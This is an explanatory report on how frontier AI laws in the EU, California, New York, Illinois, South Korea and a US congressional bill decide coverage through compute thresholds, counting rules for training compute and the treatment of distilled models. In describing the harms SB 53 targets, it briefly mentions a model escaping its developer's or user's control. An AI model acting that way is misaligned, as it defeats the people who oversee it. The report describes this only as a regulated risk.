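# How Frontier AI Laws Decide What They Cover: Compute Thresholds, Capability Tests and Boundary Cases

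## What coverage triggers are and which laws use them

Several governments now regulate the most advanced AI models, the general-purpose systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers' duties under these laws include publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, and Illinois will soon require the largest developers to hire outside auditors. Legislators wanted these duties to fall on a small number of companies, so each law needs a test, called a coverage trigger, to determine which models or companies it covers.

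The definitions of AI in these statutes are too broad to determine which models the laws should cover. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), which defines an AI model as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. That definition includes spam filters. The legislature was worried about a much narrower kind of harm, a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

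Nobody can measure that risk directly, least of all before the model exists, so lawmakers use something they can observe as a proxy. They can use what went into the model, above all the amount of computing used to train it; a fixed cutoff for that amount is a compute threshold. A capability trigger depends on what the model can do, as judged by tests or experts. A deployment trigger attaches duties to an event such as release, sale or use inside the company. Lawmakers can also use the size of the company instead of anything about the model.

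Most laws combine these triggers. SB 53 uses computing power to decide who counts as a "frontier developer", revenue to decide which of those developers have heavier duties, and release to decide when a developer must publish a report on a new model. Capability does not affect SB 53's coverage, but large developers must explain how they set and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

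### How developers make and run a model

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Pretraining sets most of them. The model predicts each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, and after every batch of predictions the training software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. One arithmetic step on such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these steps used in training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and the number of operations a chip performs each second to the car's speed.

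A rough calculation shows how large the numbers in the laws are. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the rated speed of a good AI chip of the early 2020s, would take 10^11 seconds, or a little over 3,000 years, to complete 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, if they never idled. At that rate, they would complete 10^25 operations in under twelve days and 10^23 in less than three hours.

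Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers improve it in post-training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes such enhancements as far less compute-intensive than pretraining. That fairly described the models of 2023, but developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning. The laws differ on which training stages count towards the compute total.

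In distillation, a developer uses a strong model, the teacher, to generate many answers, then trains a second model, the student, on them. The student is usually smaller, and its own training may take a small fraction of the operations used to train the teacher, but it acquires much of the teacher's skill.

Inference means running a finished model to get answers, and it does not change the model's weights. A single answer takes far less computing than a training run, but over time a popular service can use several orders of magnitude more computing on answers than it used on training. A developer can also use a lot of computing on one hard question by letting the model reason at length or by running many copies and combining the results. Models often run with scaffolding, which is software that gives them tools such as a search engine or a command line, keeps notes for them, and starts a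 new attempt when one fails. Scaffolding does not change the weights or add to training compute, but it may let a model finish a long programming job that it could not finish alone.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

The strongest argument for compute triggers is that they can apply before a model is finished. Evaluators cannot test a model's capabilities until it exists, and a trigger that applies only at release comes too late if the danger is theft of the weights or the developer's internal use of the model. A developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, because it has to reserve and pay for the chips. SB 53 makes use of this by defining frontier developers to include companies that have begun training and intend to use enough compute to cross the threshold. Afterwards, an outsider with access to records of chips and running time can check the developer's figure.

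Compute also tracks capability, though only roughly. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute, data and size increase in the right proportions. The abilities users care about improve less regularly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance jumped well above chance at about 2×10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring and doubt that the model itself changes suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* responds that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong. Whatever the cause, a regulator who knows only a model's training compute can guess its general level of capability but not which particular abilities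 it has.

That weakness is also a reason to start with compute. A capability test finds only what the tester thought to look for. If large models sometimes acquire abilities that nobody predicted, a compute threshold has some value because it selects models for examination before anyone knows which dangers to look for.

A compute threshold also leaves out smaller developers. A training run of 10^26 operations takes specialised hardware and a great deal of money, so a university group or a start-up will not cross the threshold by accident. The California legislature included this aim in the findings of SB 53, which refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The act also directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and to prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders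 can verify. Compute fits all three criteria well and a capability test would fit each of them poorly, so the criteria favour keeping some kind of numerical threshold.

The main argument against compute thresholds is that training methods improve. Research cited in the law-journal article estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate held for three years, compute would go 16 times as far, and a level of ability that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 6×10^24. That is below every threshold that current laws set for the most advanced models. Distillation and scaffolding also make the thresholds less reliable because they add ability that the compute count largely misses, and some dangers have little to do with scale.

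These objections show that a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe. They apply less strongly to the proposal in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which uses the threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny and includes a way to update it. Such a filter only needs to identify most of the models worth examining, early and with little effort. The California legislature also seems to have recognized the limits of thresholds. It found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

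### The laws and their status

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order set the first compute threshold in force anywhere and imposed reporting duties for models above it. President Trump revoked the order on entering office in 2025, but by then state legislators were already using the figure. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The governor vetoed the bill. SB 53 kept the compute threshold but dropped the cost test, and New York and Illinois followed. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also traces the Illinois threshold to the revoked order.

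The three state laws now share their main definitions almost word for word, as a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows. Governor Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version, with California's thresholds, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring interprets the laws as applying to any developer, wherever it is based, whose models are accessible to users in those states. That includes practically every major developer in the world.

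The European Union applies its AI Act of 2024 using two compute thresholds. The lower, 10^23 FLOP, comes from European Commission guidelines. Together with an ability to generate language, images or audio, it indicates that a model is "general-purpose", which gives the model's provider basic documentation duties. The higher, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself and identifies models treated as posing systemic risk; it is a tenth of the American figure. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) sets out the general-purpose test and the enforcement dates.

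Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. One of its aims is to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would keep the 10^26 compute threshold and sort developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, was pressing for a September committee session on the bill and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

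South Korea also has a national law with a compute threshold, the AI Basic Act. The Act and its decree place safety duties on models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but only if the model also uses cutting-edge technology and is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists these conditions and the resulting duties.

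| Law | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Can generate language, images or audio | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data; some relief for open-source models | Duties apply; Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026; models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
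| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | High-impact capabilities, or designation by the Commission | The above, plus model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | As above |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All: report on each new model, safety incidents within 15 days. Large: published safety framework, summaries of risk from internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
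| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Same revenue line; model developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same revenue line | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | Signed July 2026; disclosure from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
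| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 | Two higher tiers, by revenue and AI spending over three years | All: model reports, incidents within 72 hours. Large: framework, audit, registration. Very large: continuing assessment by a licensed outside body | Bill; no House floor vote by mid-September 2026 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more | Cutting-edge technology and broad impact on fundamental rights, both required | Identify, assess and mitigate risks; set up risk management; send results to the science ministry | In force since 22 January 2026; fines and investigations mostly deferred for at least a year |

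A mistake about coverage can be expensive in the United States. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, and New York and Illinois can impose up to $3 million for repeat violations. The FRONTIER Act would count each day of a continuing violation separately, at up to $1 million a day. Korea's maximum is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

### Definition, presumption, designation

The same threshold can have quite different effects depending on its legal form. In the US state laws it is a fixed definition. A "frontier model" is any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, even if the company can show that it is harmless, and a smaller model is not covered even if the state can show that it is dangerous. This makes coverage predictable for companies, but the definition is hard to change. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new one, which the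 legislature has to enact. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce change the thresholds by regulation so that they cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. But it allows only increases, so the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds to cover dangerous models if they become cheaper to train.

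The EU AI Act's test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This presumption is rebuttable, but the burden is on the provider to argue that its model lacks those capabilities, and the regulator decides.

Designation is a regulator's decision that a particular model is covered. The European Commission can designate even models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, so staying below that threshold does not guarantee that a model is exempt in the EU. SB 53 includes no such power. Designation works only if a regulator notices the model, has evidence about it and acts in time.

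Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 operations to train a model that can give expert-level help with biological weapons. The EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but California's SB 53 does not count it as a frontier model. If a rival reaches the same ability with 8×10^24 operations, its model falls below both thresholds and can be covered only by designation. If a third company uses 2×10^26 operations and gets a mediocre model, that model still meets California's definition, while in Europe the provider can argue that it does not pose systemic risk.

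The Korean law doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because a model must meet two other conditions as well as cross the compute threshold. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Later that year, Crowell & Moring counted a handful of models above 10^26. The two statements were made some months apart, and the Korean government may have counted differently. Still, the two extra conditions, which both require judgment, are probably much of the reason no model qualified.

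For many models, the form of the trigger makes no practical difference. If a large company uses 5×10^26 operations to train a model, the model scores near the top of every test, and the company offers it to millions of people, the EU and state laws all cover it and hardly anyone would object. The form matters in boundary cases, where a model's compute, capability and risk are not all high or all low. A distilled student model may have a low operation count but its teacher's abilities. A very large model that never leaves the developer's own network has a high count and great ability, but how much danger it poses depends on who can use it and for what. A modest model with good tools may do what only a much larger one could do a year earlier.

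## How training compute is counted

The thresholds in these laws are exact numbers, but a developer can only estimate how many operations a training run took. Nobody records each operation, and the software that translates a developer's code into chip instructions changes the true figure slightly. Developers commonly estimate the total either from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both methods in an annex. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, examines them in more detail.

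### Two estimates of one number

The model-based estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (another word for the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the developer trains the model. In the forward pass the model makes its prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass the training software works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations. Repeated data counts each time. One model in the annex went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. A finished model that is only answering questions needs just the forward pass, so it uses two operations per parameter per token instead of six.

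The formula leaves out some computation, mainly in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in the text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8×10^25 from the short formula and 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. Meta trained that model mostly on passages of around 8,000 tokens. The gap would widen with much longer passages, and the developer would need the detailed calculation.

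The chip-based estimate is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips actually reached. The annex applies it to a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds an hour, a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 and an assumed utilisation of 50% gives a little over 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

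Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed achieved in practice, is the hardest term to estimate. Chips spend time waiting for data to arrive from memory and for other calculations to finish, and in language-model training they typically reach between 20% and 60% of their peak. Ten thousand chips that could complete 10^26 operations in 116 days at peak speed would need about 290 days at 40% utilisation.

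Erben and colleagues found that the chip-based and operation-based estimates differed on average by a factor of 1.4 for 23 models with enough published detail. They propose that developers report both, with the geometric mean as the official figure (their annex uses the harmonic mean, but the difference is small for estimates this close). A developer who understated one estimate would then have to falsify the other to match. This check is weaker than it looks, because developers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second. That calculation already assumes a number of operations per token, normally six per parameter, so the chip-based estimate just reproduces the operation-based one. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' own counters or the power they drew.

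### Sparse models and low-precision arithmetic

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each token to only a few of many separate blocks of parameters, called experts. If a model has 2×10^12 parameters but uses only 10^11 of them for any one token, putting the total into the formula would overestimate the compute twentyfold. The Commission's annex defines P as the total, but it offers the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other models, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. The chip-based estimate needs no correction because it counts the work the chips did. Under either method, a developer can add experts to a model without adding much to its compute count.

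Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. This seems right, since models trained with the same number of operations at 32 and at 16 bits perform almost equally well. Switching from 16 to 8 bits can therefore double the count for the same chips running for the same number of days. A developer who trains at 8 bits but calculates with the chip's 16-bit speed will report about half the true figure.

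More extreme methods fit the formula badly. In some experimental models, each parameter takes only one bit, and additions replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to about 0.16 for such models. But they derive that number from the energy each operation uses, not from a count of operations, and it is hard to reconcile with a rule that counts every operation equally, however little energy it uses. The US state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot escape them by training with whole numbers. The EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations.

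### What goes into the total

The formulas give the compute used in a single piece of training, but the EU and the US states have different rules for which pieces count toward the total.

The European Commission's guidelines count training compute in two ways. For the lower threshold of 10^23, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, it counts "cumulative" compute, which in principle includes "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The guidelines list what this wider count includes and excludes. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

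The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, counts the compute used for the first training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer then makes to an existing model. California's rule is the same, as the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) shows. Neither statute defines "material". Both improve on Executive Order 14110, which left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. The law firm Cooley's alert *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that post-training can now push a model over the threshold even if pretraining did not.

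An *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the leading developers, also proposes rules for measuring training compute. These have no legal force, but they are the closest thing the industry has to a common standard.

| Computing spent on | European Commission (cumulative count) | US state laws | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts | Counts |
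| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | No separate rule |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts, including data later thrown away, unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Discarded runs and failed experiments | Does not count if only people learned from them | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Evaluation and safety testing | Does not count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
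| Training a separate model to score answers | Does not count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Does not count | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Permitted error | 30% of the reported estimate | None stated | Approximations that change the total by under 5% |

Synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training, is the most contested part of the count. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed the other 90 to pick the ten. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell from other public text. Read literally, the exemption lets a developer exclude the compute used to generate a dataset by posting the dataset online.

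Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They would count a computation only if it updates the final model's parameters or produces inputs that depend on that model's current state. Generating a general set of worked mathematics problems would not count, because any developer could train on them, as with a purchased dataset. Counting it would also treat a company that makes its own data more harshly than one that buys the same data. The argument is reasonable as policy but hard to reconcile with recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, as Erben and colleagues concede. The compute used to train a teacher model is a separate question that belongs under distillation.

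The exclusion of evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) is easier to defend. Neither makes the model more capable, and counting them would give developers close to the threshold a reason to test less. The exclusion for scoring models is less clear. In reinforcement learning, a developer often trains a second model, called a reward model, to score the first one's answers. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the reward model, but its list does not mention the compute used to run it on millions of answers. Under the general rule, that compute seems to count, since the scores shape the final model.

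The largest disagreement is over combined models. A developer can combine ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture of experts. The European Commission adds up the compute used to train all the weights that go into the new model, which gives 10^26. By default, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25, because ten combined models are not ten times as capable as one. They accept that companies could use this rule to hide compute, and would reconsider it if that happened. The Frontier Model Forum counts all the compute if the developer trains the combined model further as a whole, and otherwise treats the parts as separate models.

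The compute count also depends on where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model, including updates after release, so the count grows for as long as the provider keeps training it. A provider might contest the inclusion of later updates because Recital 111 refers only to activities "prior to deployment". Different rules apply when another company changes the model.

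### Reinforcement learning and the 10^26 line

When pretraining made up nearly all training compute, most of these questions affected only a few per cent of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU Act. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek used around 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. Erben and colleagues remark that they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

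Reinforcement learning also raises the question of whether to count the computing a model uses to produce the attempts it is then trained on. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, is the extreme case. It learned by playing against itself, and searching through possible continuations before each move took about 5.4×10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training on each move would leave out more than 99% of the computing. Erben and colleagues include the search because the positions were useful mainly for training that particular program at that stage.

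The two amounts of compute are closer in language models. A developer might train a model with 4×10^11 active parameters on 3×10^13 tokens, then improve it by reinforcement learning on 10^13 tokens that the model generates itself. Generation needs only the forward pass, so it takes two operations per parameter per token.

| Stage | Calculation | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 4×10^11 × 3×10^13 | 7.2×10^25 | 7.2×10^25 |
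| Reinforcement learning, updates | 6 × 4×10^11 × 10^13 | 2.4×10^25 | 9.6×10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning, generating the text | 2 × 4×10^11 × 10^13 | 0.8×10^25 | 1.04×10^26 |

The model crosses the American threshold, and so becomes a frontier model, only if the compute for the generated text is counted. It is covered in Europe either way, because it passed the 10^25 threshold about 14% of the way through pretraining.

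The state laws do not mention generating text during reinforcement learning, but the better reading is that it counts. They include computing "for" reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate attempts that can be scored. A developer could reply that a model "was trained using" only the operations that changed its weights. That argument would be stronger if the developer had generated the text beforehand, perhaps with a different model, and then used it for ordinary fine-tuning, even though the computing might cost the same in both cases.

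The example also assumes that the developer trains on everything the model writes. If the developer kept only one token in five, the model would have to generate 5×10^13 tokens to supply the same amount of training text. Generation would then take 4×10^25 operations, more than the updates do, and the total would be 1.36×10^26 operations.

Cases like this are hard because counting generation changes the total by about as much as measurement error does. Generation adds 8% to the count. Including attention raised the estimate for Llama by about 6%, and a similar correction here would bring pretraining and updates alone to about 1.02×10^26, which is over the threshold even without generation. The 5% that the Frontier Model Forum allows for approximations would also be enough to cross it. Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out of their detailed records any operations that together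 make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. Generation is just under 8% of the total here, so a developer could omit it even though it decides whether the model crosses the threshold. Such a tolerance matters little for a model at 5×10^26, but models near the threshold need a rule for resolving the doubt, and the US definition does not provide one.

Small amounts of post-training can also matter, and no counting rule will capture them. The Allen Institute for AI further trained its Tülu 405B model using preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this took about 5×10^20 operations, roughly one part in 80,000 of the original training compute. It raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

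### When the developer has to know

Under the EU Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that its model will cross it. Training runs usually last months, so providers usually learn this before the model crosses the threshold. The Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative training compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two-week period begins. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider arrived at it.

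A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 operations must keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model, even after release. Suppose it plans a run of 9×10^24 operations, releases the model, and six months later decides on reinforcement learning that will add 2×10^24. It must notify within two weeks of learning that the new training will take the total past 10^25. The 30% margin complicates this, because a provider may report 8×10^24 in good faith when the true figure is 1.04×10^25.

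Erben and colleagues looked at when a developer can fairly be said to know that its training will pass the compute threshold. Three to twelve months ahead, when it plans its data centres, it has only a rough idea. Small trial runs two to six weeks before training give a much better one. They propose that the duty to notify the regulator begin when the company commits chips to the final run, which they place, in different parts of the study, anywhere from a few days to four weeks before training starts. This gives the regulator an early warning but little else, because there is no model yet to test. They would add further reports once training is complete and once the model is final. They also warn that some developers may move to continuous training, with no single moment of commitment, and suggest that the duty should then begin when the company adopts a training plan that will take it past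 the threshold.

Under the state laws, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, in the words that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes from SB 53. A company that intends to use enough computing to cross the threshold can therefore qualify on the first day of pretraining, with almost all of the computing still to come. If generation counts, the developer in the example was a frontier developer from that day if it had already planned its reinforcement learning, and became one later if it thought of it only after pretraining. Budgets and chip reservations would be the obvious evidence of what it planned. Unlike the EU rule, the definition sets no deadline for notifying anyone.

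*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that before each frontier training run, developers share the expected compute, training dates and capability level with the public or trusted governments.

### Who can check the figure

Developers rarely report training compute, according to Erben and colleagues, and those who do seldom explain how they calculated it. Meta is a partial exception, having published chip numbers and other training details for Llama 3.1. When the guidelines came out in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Specialists therefore could not say whether more than a third of the candidates had crossed the lower European threshold.

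Providers of general-purpose AI models must document the computing and energy they used, although those with open-source models that pose no systemic risk may be exempt. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this documentation goes on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, but not to the public. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers where those fall short. The counting clause in the New York act does not specify a method of estimation or who should check the result.

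A regulator that has a developer's documents can compare the two estimates with each other and with the electricity bill. It can also work backwards from test scores, since a model that performs far better than expected from its declared compute warrants further checks. Erben and colleagues consider such comparisons highly feasible but admit that they cannot expose a developer who falsifies all the inputs consistently. The comparisons are also too coarse for close cases. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of a breach, but the outcome in the example above depended on a difference of only 8%.

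Cloud companies could supply independent evidence, because they record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. These records would not help much with a developer that owns its data centres or belongs to the same corporate group as its cloud provider. A determined developer could also split a training run between several providers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would also need help from other governments, especially the United States. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would start with readings from the chips themselves, which public computing centres could start contributing now. It would add cryptographic proofs and monitoring of power use and network traffic as stronger verification technology became available.

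## Distilled models

Even an exact count of training operations can badly understate what a model can do if the model learned from a stronger one. When a developer distils a teacher model into a student, the student's count normally excludes the operations used to train the teacher. The AI policy researcher Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that major AI companies routinely distil their own best models into smaller ones because those are cheaper to run. Google's Gemini Flash models, for instance, are distilled from larger Gemini models.

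### How skill passes from teacher to student

A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student to reproduce the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token at each point in a passage. These probabilities show which other words would have fitted nearly as well as the one the writer chose, so the student learns more than it would from the text alone. A developer who can only send the teacher questions has to train on its written answers. These carry less information per token, but they are still better training material than average web text, because they keep to the question and often set out the steps.

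Distillation can save especially large amounts of compute when the teacher learned by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a hard problem hundreds of times before it produces a solution worth learning from. The student trains on the solution alone, so the compute used on the failed attempts counts only toward the teacher's total.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported the results of distilling its reasoning model, R1, into a 32-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba. It fine-tuned the open model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The distilled model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the same open model, without R1's examples, it scored 47%. The distilled model was further behind R1 on graduate-level science questions, with 62.1% against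 71.5%. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass over them took about 1.5×10^21 operations. That is about 0.04% of the 3.5×10^24 operations needed to pretrain a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects older results and concludes that a developer can match a teacher model with as little as a tenth of the compute. Microsoft's Orca, which learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and another student model, MiniMA, used a fiftieth of its teacher's. In a related technique called kickstarting, which lets the student overtake its teacher, a game-playing program needed 9.58 times fewer training steps to match one trained from scratch, and its final performance was 42% higher.

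The figure of a tenth is less certain than these examples suggest. Several results give the student's size, not its training compute, and a small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on more text. A low compute figure is also weak evidence of a saving unless the student matches its teacher. The paper's most direct comparison, between models trained with and without a teacher, showed a compute saving of 60%, or a factor of 2.5. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that measuring compute savings was not the purpose of these experiments.

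### Three totals for one student

Suppose a company trains a student model with 3×10^10 parameters on 10^13 tokens, and a teacher model with 4×10^11 active parameters generates a tenth of those tokens. Training takes six operations per parameter per token and generation takes two, so training the student takes 1.8×10^24 operations and generating the teacher's text takes 0.8×10^24. Training the teacher took 3×10^26 operations.

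| What counts | Total | Above 10^25 (EU systemic risk)? | Above 10^26 (US state laws, FRONTIER Act, South Korea)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.8×10^24 | No | No |
| Plus the text the teacher wrote | 2.6×10^24 | No | No |
| Plus the teacher's own training | 3.03×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

All three totals are above 10^23, so the student would normally count as a general-purpose model in Europe whichever one applies. The heavier duties depend on whether the teacher's training compute counts. The compute the teacher used to write text matters much less. Even if the teacher had written all 10^13 tokens, the total would be 9.8×10^24, just short of the European threshold of 10^25. It would cross that threshold only if the company had also discarded some of the teacher's drafts, because the European Commission counts those too.

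### The European rules

The European Commission's guidelines produce the middle total. A provider counts the compute the teacher used to generate text, unless the text is public, but need not count "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". The law firm DLA Piper interprets the guidelines differently, advising that the total for a distilled version must take into account the operations used to create the original. Taken as a general rule, that advice contradicts the Commission's annex.

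DLA Piper's result may still be right, though, for students a company distils from its own models. The Commission regards a provider's later changes to a model as part of the same model, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models. A provider that distils its own systemic-risk model may therefore have to treat the student as a version of the teacher, with the same duties, however small the student's own compute count. The student in the example is a difficult case because it had its own large pretraining run, mostly on text the teacher did not write, and the guidelines treat such a run as the start of a new model. The provider could argue that this makes the student a separate model, and the Commission could answer that a company should not be able to avoid its duties by selling the teacher's abilities in a smaller model.

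Whether a law covers a student can also depend on its starting weights. Developers often make a small model by cutting parts out of a large one and retraining what is left, with the original as teacher. The Commission counts the compute behind any weights that a provider reuses, so most or all of the teacher's 3×10^26 operations in the example would count toward a student made this way. None would count toward a student that started from random weights and was trained on the teacher's text, though the two students might perform equally well.

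If a student model's counted training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can still designate it as posing systemic risk. To have high-impact capabilities, a model must match the most advanced models, and this standard rises as those models improve. A student that scores a few points below its teacher may therefore not meet the standard for long.

### New York's clause and its repeal

Among these jurisdictions, only New York's legislature wrote distillation into its definition of a frontier model. The version of the RAISE Act that both houses passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered any model a developer distilled from one of those, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. *NY State Has a New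 Frontier Model Bill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the bill's attention to distillation its biggest difference from earlier bills in the style of SB 1047.

An amendment added the $5 million floor on the student's cost. Under an earlier version, any distillation of a frontier model counted as a frontier model, however little it cost. A reader of Zvi's *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a blogger's commentary on the bill, pointed out that a hedge fund that had spent $100 million training specialised models might have ended up with a frontier model because an intern had spent a couple of hundred dollars distilling a large open one.

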